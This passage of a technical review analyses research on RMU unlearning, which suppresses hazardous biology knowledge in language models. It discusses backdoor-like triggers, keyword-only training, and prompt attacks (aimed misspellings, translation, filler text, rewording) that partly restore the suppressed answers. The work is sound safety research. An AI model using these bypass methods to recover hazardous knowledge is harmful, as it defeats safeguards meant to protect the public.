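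Comparing RMU to a backdoor attack describes the damage well but is less helpful for explaining the cause. In a real attack, the clean and poisoned examples are often alike except for the inserted token, so the model has little else to respond to. RMU's forget and retain sets differ in much more than a few words, so the scores fit a backdoor triggered by the topic and one triggered by particular words equally well.

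Dang and colleagues also prove a theorem about what follows once a hazard word has disturbed the activations. Let $h$ be the unlearned model's activation for the original question and $h + \varepsilon$ its activation for the question with the hazard word. The theorem assumes that $\varepsilon$ is small and behaves like Gaussian noise, with mean zero and variance $\eta$ in every dimension. Let $f$ be what the later layers compute from the activation. For a small change, $f$ is nearly linear, so the change in the output is

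$$
\Delta = f(h + \varepsilon) - f(h) \approx J^\top \varepsilon
$$

where the matrix $J$ (the Jacobian) holds the rates at which the outputs change with each element of $h$. A linear function of Gaussian noise is also Gaussian, and this gives Theorem 1:

$$
\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \eta\, J^\top J)
$$

The hazard word shifts the output at random. The shift tends to be larger when the disturbance ($\eta$) is larger and when the later layers are more sensitive to it ($J$).

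The Gaussian assumption fits RMU poorly. RMU training pushes every forget token towards the same vector $c\,u$, so a hazard word should shift activations mostly in one direction, as Łucki and colleagues found, rather than scatter them around zero. Dang and colleagues checked the assumption by plotting the changes at layer 7 along their first two principal components, and the points formed a roughly Gaussian cloud centred near zero. But the plot shows only two of 4,096 dimensions. Principal component analysis also normally subtracts the average first, which would centre the cloud on zero whatever the average shift was.

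The theorem applies to any change of wording. Replacing a wrong answer with the name of a river also changes the activations, in both the base model and the RMU model. Hazard words would be special only if their $\eta$ were unusually large, and showing that would require measuring $\eta$ for harmless words too.

The theorem suggests that a longer target vector should make RMU more fragile, because the hazard word then causes a larger disturbance. Dang and colleagues tested this by keeping RMU at layer 7 and varying the vector's length, $c$. Accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as $c$ rose, and the same happened with the corresponding setting in Adaptive RMU. A value of $c$ that gives good accuracy on ordinary MMLU may therefore give poor accuracy when a question contains a hazard word. But this result reveals little about what triggers the corruption, because $c$ determines how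 far activations move once it is triggered. Accuracy would fall with a larger $c$ even if exactly the same inputs triggered it.

They recommend applying RMU at an early layer because later layers need a larger $c$ for effective unlearning. But early layers have combined less context with each word, so RMU's response there may depend more on the word itself.

### Adding noise to the retain set

If unlearning resembles a backdoor attack, the retain term is the defence, and Dang and colleagues try to strengthen it with a method they call Random Noise Augmentation (RNA). During training, they add a small random vector $\delta$ to the base model's activations on the retain texts, here at layer 7. The model under training then has to match this noisy version:

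$$
\lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - (h_{\text{base}}(t) + \delta) \rVert^2, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu I)
$$

The method leaves the forget term unchanged and adds no noise when the finished model is in use. It is meant to blur the boundary between hazard words and other words, so that a single hazard word is a less clear signal.

The recovery rate, the share of the lost accuracy that was regained, was 34.2% for RMU and 81.7% for Adaptive RMU. Accuracy on the altered questions rose from 47.3% to 52.3% for RMU and from 43.3% to 56.6% for Adaptive RMU. RMU's accuracy on the hazardous WMDP questions, which should stay low, rose only slightly, from 28.2% to 29.8%.

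It isn't obvious why this works. If $\delta$ is drawn afresh at each step, the average of the noisy loss is

$$
\mathbb{E}_\delta \lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{base}} - \delta \rVert^2 = \lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \nu d
$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The noise only adds a constant, so on average the model is aiming for exactly the same activations as before. The benefit must come from the randomness of the individual training steps, which may keep the model from settling on a very sharp rule. Ordinary weight decay, which discourages large weights, raised RMU to 49.7%, about half of the gain from RNA. But it lowered Adaptive RMU to 39.2%, so it isn't a reliable substitute.

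Dang and colleagues instead explain the benefit with a second theorem. It assumes that a model trained with RNA has the same activations as the ordinary unlearned model plus random noise. The probability that the hazard word then no longer raises the model's loss is approximately

$$
\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert g' \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)^{-1}\right]
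$$

where $g'$ and $g$ are the gradients of the loss with and without the hazard word. More noise (a larger $\nu$) raises the probability, but never above one half. If the two kinds of noise are equally strong and the gradients equally long, it is about 35%. This is a weak guarantee, and the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

Those experiments had mixed results for RMU on Zephyr-7B. RNA lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points on the questions with longer phrases. But on Llama-3-8B, it raised RMU's accuracy on the altered questions from 34.4% to 47.3%.

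On ordinary college biology questions with no inserted word, RNA raised the accuracy of the RMU version of Llama-3-8B from 34.7% to 60.4%, while accuracy on WMDP rose by only 3.2 points. Removing the hazardous knowledge therefore did not require losing so much college biology. RNA seems to have narrowed the trigger, whatever it was, so that it excludes much of a neighbouring subject, as well as weakening the response to one virus's name.

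### Two other attempts at a narrower trigger

In *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticize RMU for disturbing every dimension of an activation alike. Their method, SRMU, compares the average activation of each dimension on the forget and retain sets. It gives a weight close to 1 to dimensions that are relatively more active on the forget set, and a lower weight to the others. The forget target is then $c\,(V \odot I)$, where $V$ is a random list of plus and minus ones, $I$ is the list of weights, and $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication.

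The new loss selects which parts of an activation to corrupt, but it doesn't directly control which inputs trigger the corruption. A model could satisfy it by responding to the same hazard words as before and corrupting its activations more precisely. With Wikitext as the retain set, Zephyr-7B scores 57.1% on MMLU and 27.2% on WMDP, close to the 56.9% and 28.4% it scores with RMU. Chen and colleagues don't test harmless questions that contain hazard words, so any improvement on them is speculative.

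Their other experiment is more informative about the trigger. They replaced Wikitext with texts from the same fields as the forget set, so that the two sets shared more vocabulary. For biology, 20.8% of single words overlapped. RMU then worked much less well. Accuracy on WMDP biology fell only from 64.7% to 48.5%, even though MMLU dropped to 51.9%. SRMU reached 38.3% on WMDP biology with MMLU at 52.5%.

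This failure is some evidence against the view that RMU only learns a list of hazard words. Li and colleagues built their biology retain set by filtering out papers with hazardous keywords, and Chen and colleagues appear to have used that set, so those keywords should still distinguish it from the forget set. The failure suggests that RMU normally relies on something broader, such as the general vocabulary of biology or biology as a subject, which can't separate the two sets when both contain it. However, the filter may have missed some hazardous papers, and no one has checked whether a word list would have separated these particular texts.

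Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, act on the trigger more directly. When they trained a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris, it also forgot that the capital of Spain is Madrid, 84% as strongly by their measure. To see why, take one training step on one token. It changes a weight matrix $W$ by

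$$
\Delta W = -\lambda\, g\, a^\top
$$

where $a$ is the activation entering the matrix, $g$ is the gradient at its output and $\lambda$ is the learning rate. For some other text, with activation $a'$, the matrix's output then changes by

$$
\Delta W\, a' = -\lambda\,(a \cdot a')\, g
$$

The step therefore affects any text whose activation overlaps with $a$. The activations for sentences about capitals overlap heavily, so training on one sentence changes how the model processes the others.

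CIR removes the common part before computing the step. Sondej and Yang subtract the average activation and the 24 main directions in which activations vary, and they do the same for gradients with 36 directions. What remains of $a$ is closer to what is unusual about that sentence. They calculate these directions from the forget set, so if every text in it is about dangerous biology, they probably remove that shared subject too. CIR should therefore make the trigger depend less on the topic and more on individual facts.

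The training's effect could still depend on words. In the Paris example, the training counts as successful if it also affects the rewording "France's capital is Paris", but that sentence keeps the words "France", "capital" and "Paris", so a rule tied to those three words would pass.

The CIR paper compared CIR with circuit breakers on Llama-3.1-8B, using 112 WMDP biology questions, after an attacker had tried to restore the knowledge with further training on related facts. CIR lowered accuracy 80 times as much as circuit breakers did. CIR training stopped once loss on Wikitext had risen by 0.1%, while circuit breakers were allowed a 3% rise. The 0.1% limit on general damage is strict, but Wikitext is a poor test for the damage described in this section, because its Wikipedia articles seldom mention a coronavirus. RMU also appeared to do little damage on standard MMLU, but the damage showed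 when "SARS-CoV-2" was among the answer choices.

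## Training on keywords alone

In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed RMU's forget set, whereas the "SARS-CoV-2" experiments changed only the test questions. They trained with RMU on small random samples of the forget set, and then on only the keywords from those samples. If training on the keywords alone makes a model fail on hazardous questions, words are enough to build the trigger.

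### Thirty papers instead of 600

RMU training on WMDP biology normally uses 600 papers and goes through them once. Pal and colleagues measured its effect on Zephyr-7B with the score

$$
\text{unlearning score} = 100 - \text{WMDP accuracy in per cent}
$$

A higher score means the model has lost more, and guessing among the four options scores 75. The figures for the smaller sets are averages over five random samples.

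| Forget set | Passes through it | Unlearning score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 35.35 | 58.48 |
| All 600 papers | 1 | 69.46 | 57.48 |
| Random 10% (60 papers) | 10 | 72.43 | 56.66 |
| Random 5% (30 papers) | 20 | 72.03 | 56.69 |

Training on 30 papers worked about as well as training on 600. The slightly higher score with 30 papers probably means little, since the five samples had a standard deviation of 1.78. Reading 30 papers 20 times makes 600 readings, the same as in standard training, so the extra passes didn't add training overall. Even six papers were enough, but only after more than 70 passes. Training apparently takes a certain number of steps, and it hardly matters whether each step uses a new paper.

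Pal and colleagues also picked papers by three rules more elaborate than random selection, but these did little better. Negative preference optimization, which doesn't target activations, gave a similar result, scoring 74.11 with the full set and 72.47 with a random 5%, so the effect isn't unique to RMU.

The biology questions in WMDP cover far more facts than six papers contain, so RMU can't be removing facts one at a time. This agrees with Łucki and colleagues' finding that the knowledge survives underneath the noise. The model applies what it learns from the six papers to much of the field.

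A 5% sample of the forget set contains about 14% of the full set's distinct keywords. Pal and colleagues find this surprisingly high and suggest that it helps explain why so few papers suffice. But common words recur, so a small sample of any collection contains more than its share of the vocabulary. As a rule of thumb, the number of distinct words grows roughly as the square root of a text's length, so we would expect a 5% sample to contain about 22% of them, more than the 14% found.

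The other 86% of the keywords never appeared in the forget texts the model trained on. If it had learned a strict list of keywords, questions whose only keywords came from that 86% should not have been corrupted, yet the overall score was no worse. But the missing keywords are probably rare, and almost any question about microbes also contains a common word such as "virus" or "infection".

### Keywords without sentences

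Pal and colleagues extracted the keywords by asking o1, a language model from OpenAI, to mark every word in the papers related to chemistry, biology or disease. They kept only the marked words, in their original order, and trained RMU on them for 300 passes. The prompt didn't single out dangerous words, so "enzyme" and "penicillin" qualify along with "anthrax", and the result is closer to the vocabulary of a field than to a list of hazards.

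Pal and colleagues write that training on keywords alone "captures the majority of the unlearning effect", but it doesn't match training on the full text. The same held across the sample sizes they tried. They also had the models continue two passages from the forget set, one on urinary infections and one on vaccines. The keyword-trained model and the models trained on whole papers all produced nonsense. In the vaccine example, the keyword-trained model produced mostly "were" and "and", while the others produced symbols and fragments of words.

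Three hundred passes over a sample of 30 papers is 9,000 readings, 15 times the usual number. Two unusual features of bare lists may explain why training takes so long and still falls short.

A list of keywords lacks the grammar of a sentence. The retain set consists of grammatical text, so the model could lower the RMU loss by responding to the missing grammar. Ordinary exam questions are grammatical and would not trigger this response. Accuracy on them did fall, so the model must have learned more than this, but some of the training may have been wasted.

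The lists also do little to train the model to sustain the corruption after a keyword. In a full paper, the forget term rewards corrupting the ordinary words after "virulence" too. In a list, nearly every token belongs to a keyword, so a switch $g(t)$ that turned on at each keyword and off straight afterwards would satisfy the forget term just as well. The corruption might then partly fade by the end of a question, where the model picks its answer. Measuring $\delta(t)$ in a keyword-trained model would test this.

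### What a list of words can teach

Pal and colleagues infer that a few high-impact keywords may drive unlearning on these benchmarks. Their experiment shows that RMU can work without sentences, arguments or stated facts in its training text. A list of terms such as "anthrax", "vector" and "antigen" doesn't tell anyone how to do anything, so most of RMU's effect can come from text that contains no usable harmful information. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that RMU responds to harmful meaning, although some disease names have dangerous associations of their own.

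This is much easier to explain with a topic trigger. Anyone who read "penicillin, cephalosporin, *Escherichia coli*, urine" would recognise the subject at once, and the model's early layers may detect it too. Training could then tie the corruption to the subject, with the list serving only to bring that subject up.

The experiment also doesn't establish what RMU learns in standard training. A model trained only on keywords can learn only from them, but a model trained on whole papers could also learn to respond to their style or to what they discuss. One test would be to train on the same papers without their keywords. The o1 prompt already produces most of this text, because it requests a copy of each paper with an asterisk in place of every keyword. The asterisks would have to be removed, or the model might learn to respond to them. If training on the remaining text also lowered accuracy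 on WMDP, that would show that whole papers give standard RMU more than keywords to learn from.

A further control would be to train on a list of terms from a harmless field, such as geology, and check whether that also ruins the model's answers on biology.

Pal and colleagues compared the models trained on whole papers by blending the weights of one trained on a small sample with those of one trained on the full set. The unlearning score stayed about the same whatever the proportions. This suggests that training on the sample and on the full set leads to similar solutions, but the test is fairly easy to pass because both models start from the same weights and RMU changes only a few layers. Blending a keyword-trained model with a standard one would give at least a hint of whether they have learned the same trigger.

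### Questions without the listed words

To settle whether a keyword-trained model responds to words or to the topic, researchers could test it on questions about the same subject that contain none of the words it trained on. The model should answer normally if it responds only to those words, and fail if it responds to the topic. Neither Pal and colleagues nor the 2026 papers on selecting tokens report such a test. Ordinary WMDP scores can't replace it, because the questions are full of biological terms.

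The test would be difficult with all 600 papers, since their keywords must include nearly every common word in the field. A researcher could instead train a model on the much shorter list of keywords from six papers, then sort the WMDP questions by whether they contain any of those words. The researcher would need to compare tokens as well as words, because a model trained on "virulence" has already seen part of "virology" if the tokenizer starts both with "vir".

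The trigger could also fall between a word and a topic. Words with related meanings tend to have similar activations, even in early layers, so a model trained on "influenza" might respond to "measles" regardless of the rest of the passage. Questions in everyday language, such as the one about winter colds, would help distinguish this from a true topic trigger.

| Question to a keyword-trained model | Responds to the listed words | Responds to related words too | Responds to the topic |
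|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a listed word | corrupted | corrupted | corrupted |
| Contains only unlisted biological terms | normal | corrupted | corrupted |
| Raises the subject in everyday words | normal | normal or weakly corrupted | corrupted |

### Redundant papers

Pal and colleagues suspect that small samples work because the forget texts are correlated with one another, and therefore redundant, and that the effect would shrink if the texts were independent and identically distributed. But the effect depends on how varied the texts are rather than on whether they are independent. Papers drawn independently from one narrow field would still resemble each other, so a few of them would still represent the rest.

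Their results on MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text, allow a rough check. They used RMU to make one model forget the Harry Potter books and another forget BBC News articles, then measured how well each could still recite the text. For the books, the recitation score fell from 99.56 to 5.38 with the full forget set and to 4.01 with a random 5% of it. For the news, it fell from 58.29 to 21.00 with the full set and to 20.15 with 5%. But the standard deviation across samples was 7.50 for the news, against 1.58 for the books. News articles presumably vary more than chapters of one series, so the result depends more on which ones are sampled. The two experiments also used different models and numbers of passes, either of which could contribute to the difference.

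Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) also found in *UPCORE* that unlearning spreads to texts left out of training. They dropped the forget examples whose activations differed most from the rest, and training on the remaining examples still made the model partly forget the dropped ones. The model also lost less of its other knowledge than when trained on the full set.

Redundancy explains why thirty papers can replace 600, but it doesn't show whether the trained model responds to words or topics, because papers on infectious disease share both vocabulary and subject.

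### Giving some tokens more weight

Other researchers keep the forget texts whole and apply the forget loss more strongly to some tokens than to others. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, weight each token by the model's uncertainty just before it, which they measure as the entropy

$$
H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)
$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability the model gives to each possible next token $v$. Entropy tends to be high before a name, where many continuations are plausible, and low before a predictable "the". Their forget loss is gradient ascent, which directly lowers the probability of the forget text. They compared entropy weights with two simpler rules that apply the loss only to nouns or only to named entities, which a standard language-processing program, spaCy, picks out. These are their results for StableLM Zephyr 3B, in per cent.

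| Tokens that receive the forget loss | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.02 | 45.04 |
| All, equally | 39.83 | 35.13 |
| Nouns only | 38.57 | 34.30 |
| Named entities only | 36.45 | 35.06 |
| All, weighted by entropy | 36.45 | 35.22 |

Koh and colleagues chose settings that lowered MMLU accuracy to about 35% for every method, so that the WMDP scores would be comparable. At that level, training on named entities alone lowered WMDP biology accuracy more than training on every token equally, but none of the methods was very selective. Training on named entities removed 59% of the model's biology accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, and 50% of its general knowledge accuracy above that level. Training on every token equally removed 47% and 49%. With 1,273 questions, the 3.4-point gap between the two methods on WMDP biology could be partly chance.

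The result resembles that of the keyword experiment, but it is weaker evidence about triggers. The model still processed the sentences around each name. Gradient ascent also penalises the model for predicting a name, so it acts on the activations just before the name. This method can identify words worth making unpredictable, but not words that cause corruption when the model processes them.

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, let the retain set decide which tokens matter. For each token $i$ of a forget text they define a conflict

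$$
\kappa_i = \min_{\theta}\,\Big[\,R(\theta) - R^{*} + \ell_i(\theta) - \ell^{\min}\Big]
$$

where $R(\theta)$ is the retain loss of a model with weights $\theta$, $R^{*}$ is the lowest retain loss possible, $\ell_i$ is the forget loss on that token and $\ell^{\min}$ is its lowest possible value. The conflict is small if some model can forget the token and still do well on the retain set. Computing this for every token would take far too long, so they train a simple scorer on the model's activations alongside the unlearning itself.

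Yüce and colleagues compared their scorer's output on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, with labels for the tokens that carry the information to be forgotten. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, their scorer reached 75, while entropy and a rule that selects nouns reached 67 to 68. Being a noun is therefore only a moderate guide to whether a token matters. Better labels didn't guarantee better unlearning. Yüce and colleagues rated each method by how much it made the model forget minus how much else it damaged. On Llama-3.2-1B, plain gradient ascent with perfect labels scored 39.5. A method with no labels, but with a forget loss that levels off, scored slightly higher at 41.5. Combining perfect labels with that kind of loss scored 86.2.

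RMU, which gives every token the same target, scored 85.9 on Llama-3.1-8B, against 91.7 for the paper's method. These tests involved fictitious authors and, for most methods, public figures, so they don't show which words matter in hazardous biology. They do raise the question of why RMU scores so well without token weights.

A likely answer is that RMU's retain term already does some of the selecting. When a virology paper and a Wikipedia article both open with "The", the two terms of the RMU loss compete over a single activation $h$. If the two texts count equally, the loss for that token is

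$$
\lVert h - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h - h_{\text{base}} \rVert^2, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \quad h = \frac{c\,u + \alpha\, h_{\text{base}}}{1 + \alpha}
$$

Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, so the activation moves less than a thousandth of the way to the target. RMU therefore barely changes a token's activation if the model can't distinguish the token's uses in the forget set from those in the retain set.

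When the model can tell that a token comes from the forget set, training can change the token's activations with little conflict with the retain loss. This is true of ordinary words as well as hazard words. Halfway through a virology paper, the model can tell that even "the" comes from the forget set. The low conflict for "the" is consistent with a trigger based on either surface wording or topic.

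## Misspelled and reworded questions

Changing the text of a hazardous question while keeping its meaning is another way to test what RMU responds to. Misspelling or rewording should bring back correct answers if RMU has a surface trigger, but not if it has a topic trigger. In the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, some misspellings appear to restore many of the lost answers, while rewording in English restores few or none.

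### How early layers rebuild a broken word

A stray character or two swapped letters can break even a common word into several tokens, some of them rare. The model must then work out which word the pieces form, a process researchers call detokenization. RMU changes only layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr-7B. If the model has rebuilt the word by those layers, RMU can respond to it despite the misspelling. Otherwise, those layers have only the pieces to work with.

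In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied this process in Llama2-7B, which also has 32 layers. They split words that normally have their own token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked whether the activation at the last piece was closer to the vector for the whole word than to any other vector in the vocabulary. The share of words that matched rose after layer 4 and peaked at over 80% around layer 15. They report a similar trend in Mistral-7B, the model Zephyr-7B was made from.

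With typing errors, the peak came at about the same layer but reached only about 40%, and a third of the misspelled words did not match at any layer. By this measure, the model recognises many misspelled words only after the layers that RMU changes, or not at all.

Many hazard words are technical terms, such as "virulence", that the tokenizer splits even when they are spelled correctly. To study such words, Kaplan and colleagues fed Llama2-7B's activation at the last piece back into the model and prompted it to repeat the word. The model repeated 64% of the words when the activations came from layers 5 to 7, which gave the best results. Llama2-7B has therefore usually assembled a correctly spelled technical term by about the depth where RMU acts in Zephyr-7B.

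Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found that rebuilding starts earlier. They paired split words that Llama2-7B rebuilt well with split words that it rebuilt badly, and copied activations from the first kind into the second, one layer at a time. Copying the activation after layer 2 was enough to transfer most of the well-rebuilt word when the words were in two pieces, but words in six pieces required copying after layer 6. This is compatible with the later peak that Kaplan and colleagues found, because an activation can contain enough information for later layers to identify a word before it resembles the word's own vector. Among the twelve models Busigin and Pinter tested, those that encode word order the same way as Zephyr-7B needed one to five layers.

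Where a word is split also affects whether the model recognizes it. Llama2-7B treats "ad" followed by "vanced" almost exactly like the intact word "advanced", and predicts words such as "technology" next. After "advance" followed by "d", it predicts endings such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word. Splitting a hazard word therefore doesn't always stop a model from recognizing it. Busigin and Pinter studied only words that are a single token when intact, so it is unclear whether technical terms behave the same way.

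### Characters inserted at random, and aimed changes

Łucki and colleagues first inserted stray characters into the WMDP biology questions at regular intervals, using 13 kinds of insertion and six spacings. The RMU model seemed to discuss hazardous subjects more readily, but its accuracy did not change significantly.

This isn't strong evidence against a surface trigger. Corruption continues once it has started, so one intact hazard word may be enough to ruin the answer. Suppose a question contains six hazard words, and random insertions disguise each of them with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. The chance of disguising all six is

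$$
0.7^6 \approx 0.12
$$

so about seven questions in eight would still contain a trigger. This explanation doesn't work for the closest spacing, where the insertions break up every word. There, the text may simply have become too hard for a 7-billion-parameter model to read.

Łucki and colleagues then aimed their changes at the words that set off the corruption. On these altered questions, the RMU model came within 2.2 percentage points of the base model. On the original questions, the base model had scored 64.4% and the RMU model 29.9%, a gap of 34.5 points. The share of the gap that closed is

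$$
\frac{34.5 - 2.2}{34.5} \approx 94\%
$$

However, the gap would also close if the altered text confused the base model. The 2.2 points are only the difference between the two scores, so how much RMU recovered depends on the base model's score on the altered questions. The table works through three hypothetical values.

| Base model on the altered questions | RMU model, 2.2 points lower | RMU's gain over 29.9% | Share of the lost accuracy recovered |
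|---|---|---|---|
| 64.4% (no loss) | 62.2% | 32.3 points | 94% |
| 50.0% | 47.8% | 17.9 points | 52% |
| 32.1% | 29.9% | none | 0% |

The last row is very unlikely, because Łucki and colleagues write that the aimed changes "greatly improved" accuracy on the benchmark. They also chose the characters that least affected the base model. But some loss is likely because the text was still badly misspelled, so 94% is best read as an upper limit on the recovery.

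Another measurement shows directly that the RMU model's behaviour changed. Łucki and colleagues had the base model continue the WMDP questions for 50 tokens, and then measured how unlikely the RMU model found those continuations. Their measure was perplexity,

$$
\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i)\right)
$$

where $p(t_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th token of the continuation. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. After the original questions, the RMU model's perplexity was 2,373, about 1,600 times the base model's. After the altered questions it was between 22 and 213, depending on how much they had changed, and 31 at the setting that gave the 2.2-point gap. A drop in the base model's accuracy couldn't explain this. But even the lowest value was roughly 16 times the base model's,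 so the RMU model was still far from normal.

The questions altered for Zephyr-7B also raised the score of a second model, the RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, by up to 29%. Łucki and colleagues don't specify whether this means percentage points. Li and colleagues reported a score of 34.0% for that model, so a 29% improvement would bring it to 63% if it means percentage points, or 44% if it is relative. Either way, the changes did more than exploit a quirk of one trained model.

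### Why misspelling doesn't single out words

RMU could miss misspelled questions even if its trigger is topic or harmful meaning rather than surface wording. The aimed changes apparently left much of the text understandable, but the subject may become clear only after the layers RMU relies on. Kaplan and colleagues found that misspelled words were most recognisable around layer 15, while RMU in Zephyr-7B can use only information available by layer 7. If the subject becomes clear at layer 12, the later layers can still answer the question, but a topic or harm trigger in layers 5 to 7 would have missed it.

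The misspelling results are therefore good evidence that RMU depends on how easily the model's early layers can decode the text, but weaker evidence that it responds to particular words. In the "virulence" question, the example that Łucki and colleagues publish, the changes also affect ordinary words, so a short list of technical terms may not account for the whole effect.

Łucki and colleagues also gave the altered questions to two models that they had trained with NPO and DPO, methods that don't target activations. These models scored 29.5% and 27.9% on the original questions, and they too scored higher on the altered ones. This suggests that the base model, Zephyr-7B, could read the altered questions, because scores could hardly have risen otherwise.

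It makes the result less specific to RMU, though. All three methods may have trained the models to respond to hazard words, or the effect of the training may fade on text that looks unlike the training text, whatever the models had learned to respond to. The training texts were presumably all spelled normally, so nothing in the training would have taught the models to treat misspelled questions the same way. To separate these explanations, one could misspell the forget texts too and train on both versions. If the misspelled questions then triggered the corruption, the earlier failure came from a lack of such examples. If they still didn't, layers 5 to 7 probably can't recognise the words or the subject in that form.

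### Rewording to avoid hazard words

Rewording doesn't have the same problem, since the early layers can easily process correctly spelled everyday words. Łucki and colleagues reworded prompts to avoid keywords and found that this did not significantly improve the RMU model's responsiveness. The test was informal and had no scores, but the result fits poorly with their conclusion that the model is very sensitive to keywords.

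In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested rewording more systematically on RMU versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They turned questions into poems and conversations, replaced jargon with simpler vocabulary, and replaced technical terms with letters defined at the start. They also translated questions into other languages and put unrelated filler text or five answered exam questions before them. They expected replacing the jargon to help if technical vocabulary was stopping the model from answering.

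The headline result, that simple changes can raise accuracy more than tenfold, applies to LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent. RMU's accuracy at most tripled, from a very low level. The next table gives RMU's results on WMDP in per cent, before and after the most effective of some forty changes. The share of questions answered is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Model and subject | Most effective change | Accuracy | Questions answered | Accuracy on answered questions |
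|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | translation | 14.6 → 29.3 | 37 → 91 | 39.1 → 32.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | five answered law questions | 10.6 → 24.1 | 27 → 65 | 39.8 → 37.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, biology | five answered mathematics questions | 10.8 → 21.3 | 36 → 70 | 29.6 → 30.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, cybersecurity | jargon replaced in question and options | 6.0 → 16.4 | 18 → 60 | 33.6 → 27.4 |

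The starting scores are well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models often wrote something other than one of the four letters, and Doshi and Stickland counted this as wrong. Accuracy in their test is therefore a product:

$$
\text{accuracy} = \text{share answered} \times \text{accuracy on answered questions}
$$

Answering every question with a letter can raise a model's score to 25% even if it has no knowledge of the subject. The increases in the table come from the first factor. In the last row, replacing the jargon led Llama-3 to answer another 42% of the questions, and accuracy rose by 10.4 points. If its earlier answers stayed the same, about a quarter of the additional answers were right, as expected from guessing.

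Doshi and Stickland conclude that RMU and LLMU teach the model a filter against harmful questions instead of removing knowledge, and that simple prompts can bypass this filter. The first claim agrees with the evidence that RMU adds noise on top of intact knowledge. But in their RMU results, the prompts mostly changed how often the model gave a scorable answer. Reporting only the best of forty changes also tends to overstate the effect, because some will score well by luck.

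### More answers or better answers

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, separated these two effects by scoring each model in two ways. One method graded the answer the model wrote. The other took whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest score, even when it would have written something else. On the original WMDP biology questions, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 14.3% by the first method and 30.2% by the second. The model and the questions were the same, so this difference comes entirely from the scoring.

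If rewording had stopped the corruption, the second score should have risen towards the base model's 66.5%. These are their results for the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, in per cent.

| Version of the question | Answered with a letter | Accuracy on those answers | Accuracy by letter scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.9 | 38.7 | 30.2 |
| Jargon removed from the question | 30.8 | 38.8 | 29.7 |
| Technical terms replaced with letters | 33.7 | 36.4 | 28.5 |
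| Conversation | 22.7 | 41.2 | 28.9 |
| Poem | 29.9 | 43.7 | 31.1 |
| English filler text first | 35.9 | 41.6 | 32.3 |
| Latin filler text first | 47.4 | 40.6 | 33.4 |

None of the four rewordings changed the score in the last column by more than two points. With 1,273 questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Each rewording also made the model less likely to answer with a letter. On an RMU version of Llama-3-8B, accuracy by letter scores was 27.7% on the original questions and between 25.3% and 28.3% on the four rewordings.

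Simple changes to the questions did raise accuracy with another method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). Adding Hindi filler text before the English question raised the accuracy of an ELM version of Zephyr-7B to 57.3%, so the test can detect hidden knowledge in some models. The same filler barely changed accuracy with RMU, as measured by letter scores.

The RMU model was more accurate on questions it answered with a letter. On the original questions, its letter scores were right for 38.9% of those and 25.2% of the rest. One explanation is that some questions corrupt the activations only slightly, so the model can still follow the format and use some of its knowledge. This would fit the bacteria conversation, where the answer began sensibly. Another explanation is that the questions it answers with a letter happen to be easier. The base model's accuracy on the same two groups of questions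 would help to distinguish these explanations.

Removing the noise direction brings the knowledge back, so Jang and colleagues go too far in describing RMU as robust knowledge removal. They describe it that way partly because simple classifiers trained on its activations couldn't recover the answers. The rewording results show that the noise is hard to avoid.

### Question formats

Some unlearning methods depend heavily on the form of a question. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, trained models to forget facts about famous people with refusal training, DPO, gradient ascent and NPO. Refusal training on question-answer pairs lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent on running text lowered it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions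 and 20% on multiple-choice questions. Ye and colleagues suggest that these methods may only suppress particular answer tokens. A multiple-choice question would then get around the training because the model only has to produce a letter such as "A".

RMU also trains on running text, but it works on multiple-choice questions. It corrupts activations while the model is processing the question, so it works whether the answer is a letter or a sentence.

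Removing the chat format around a question also has little effect on RMU. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 31.7% on WMDP biology with the markers that structure a chat and 29.9% without them. By contrast, a DPO model that Łucki and colleagues trained only with the markers scored 28.7% with them and 46.8% without them. The DPO model's new behaviour apparently depended on the chat format, and there was no reason to expect the same of RMU.

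*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes a broader claim, based on tests across many languages. It suggests that the methods it evaluates suppress "syntactic routes rather than semantic pathways". The English results for RMU don't fit that description well. Turning a question into a poem or a conversation changes its syntax a great deal, but the RMU model's accuracy stays close to chance.

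### Hazard words that survive rewording

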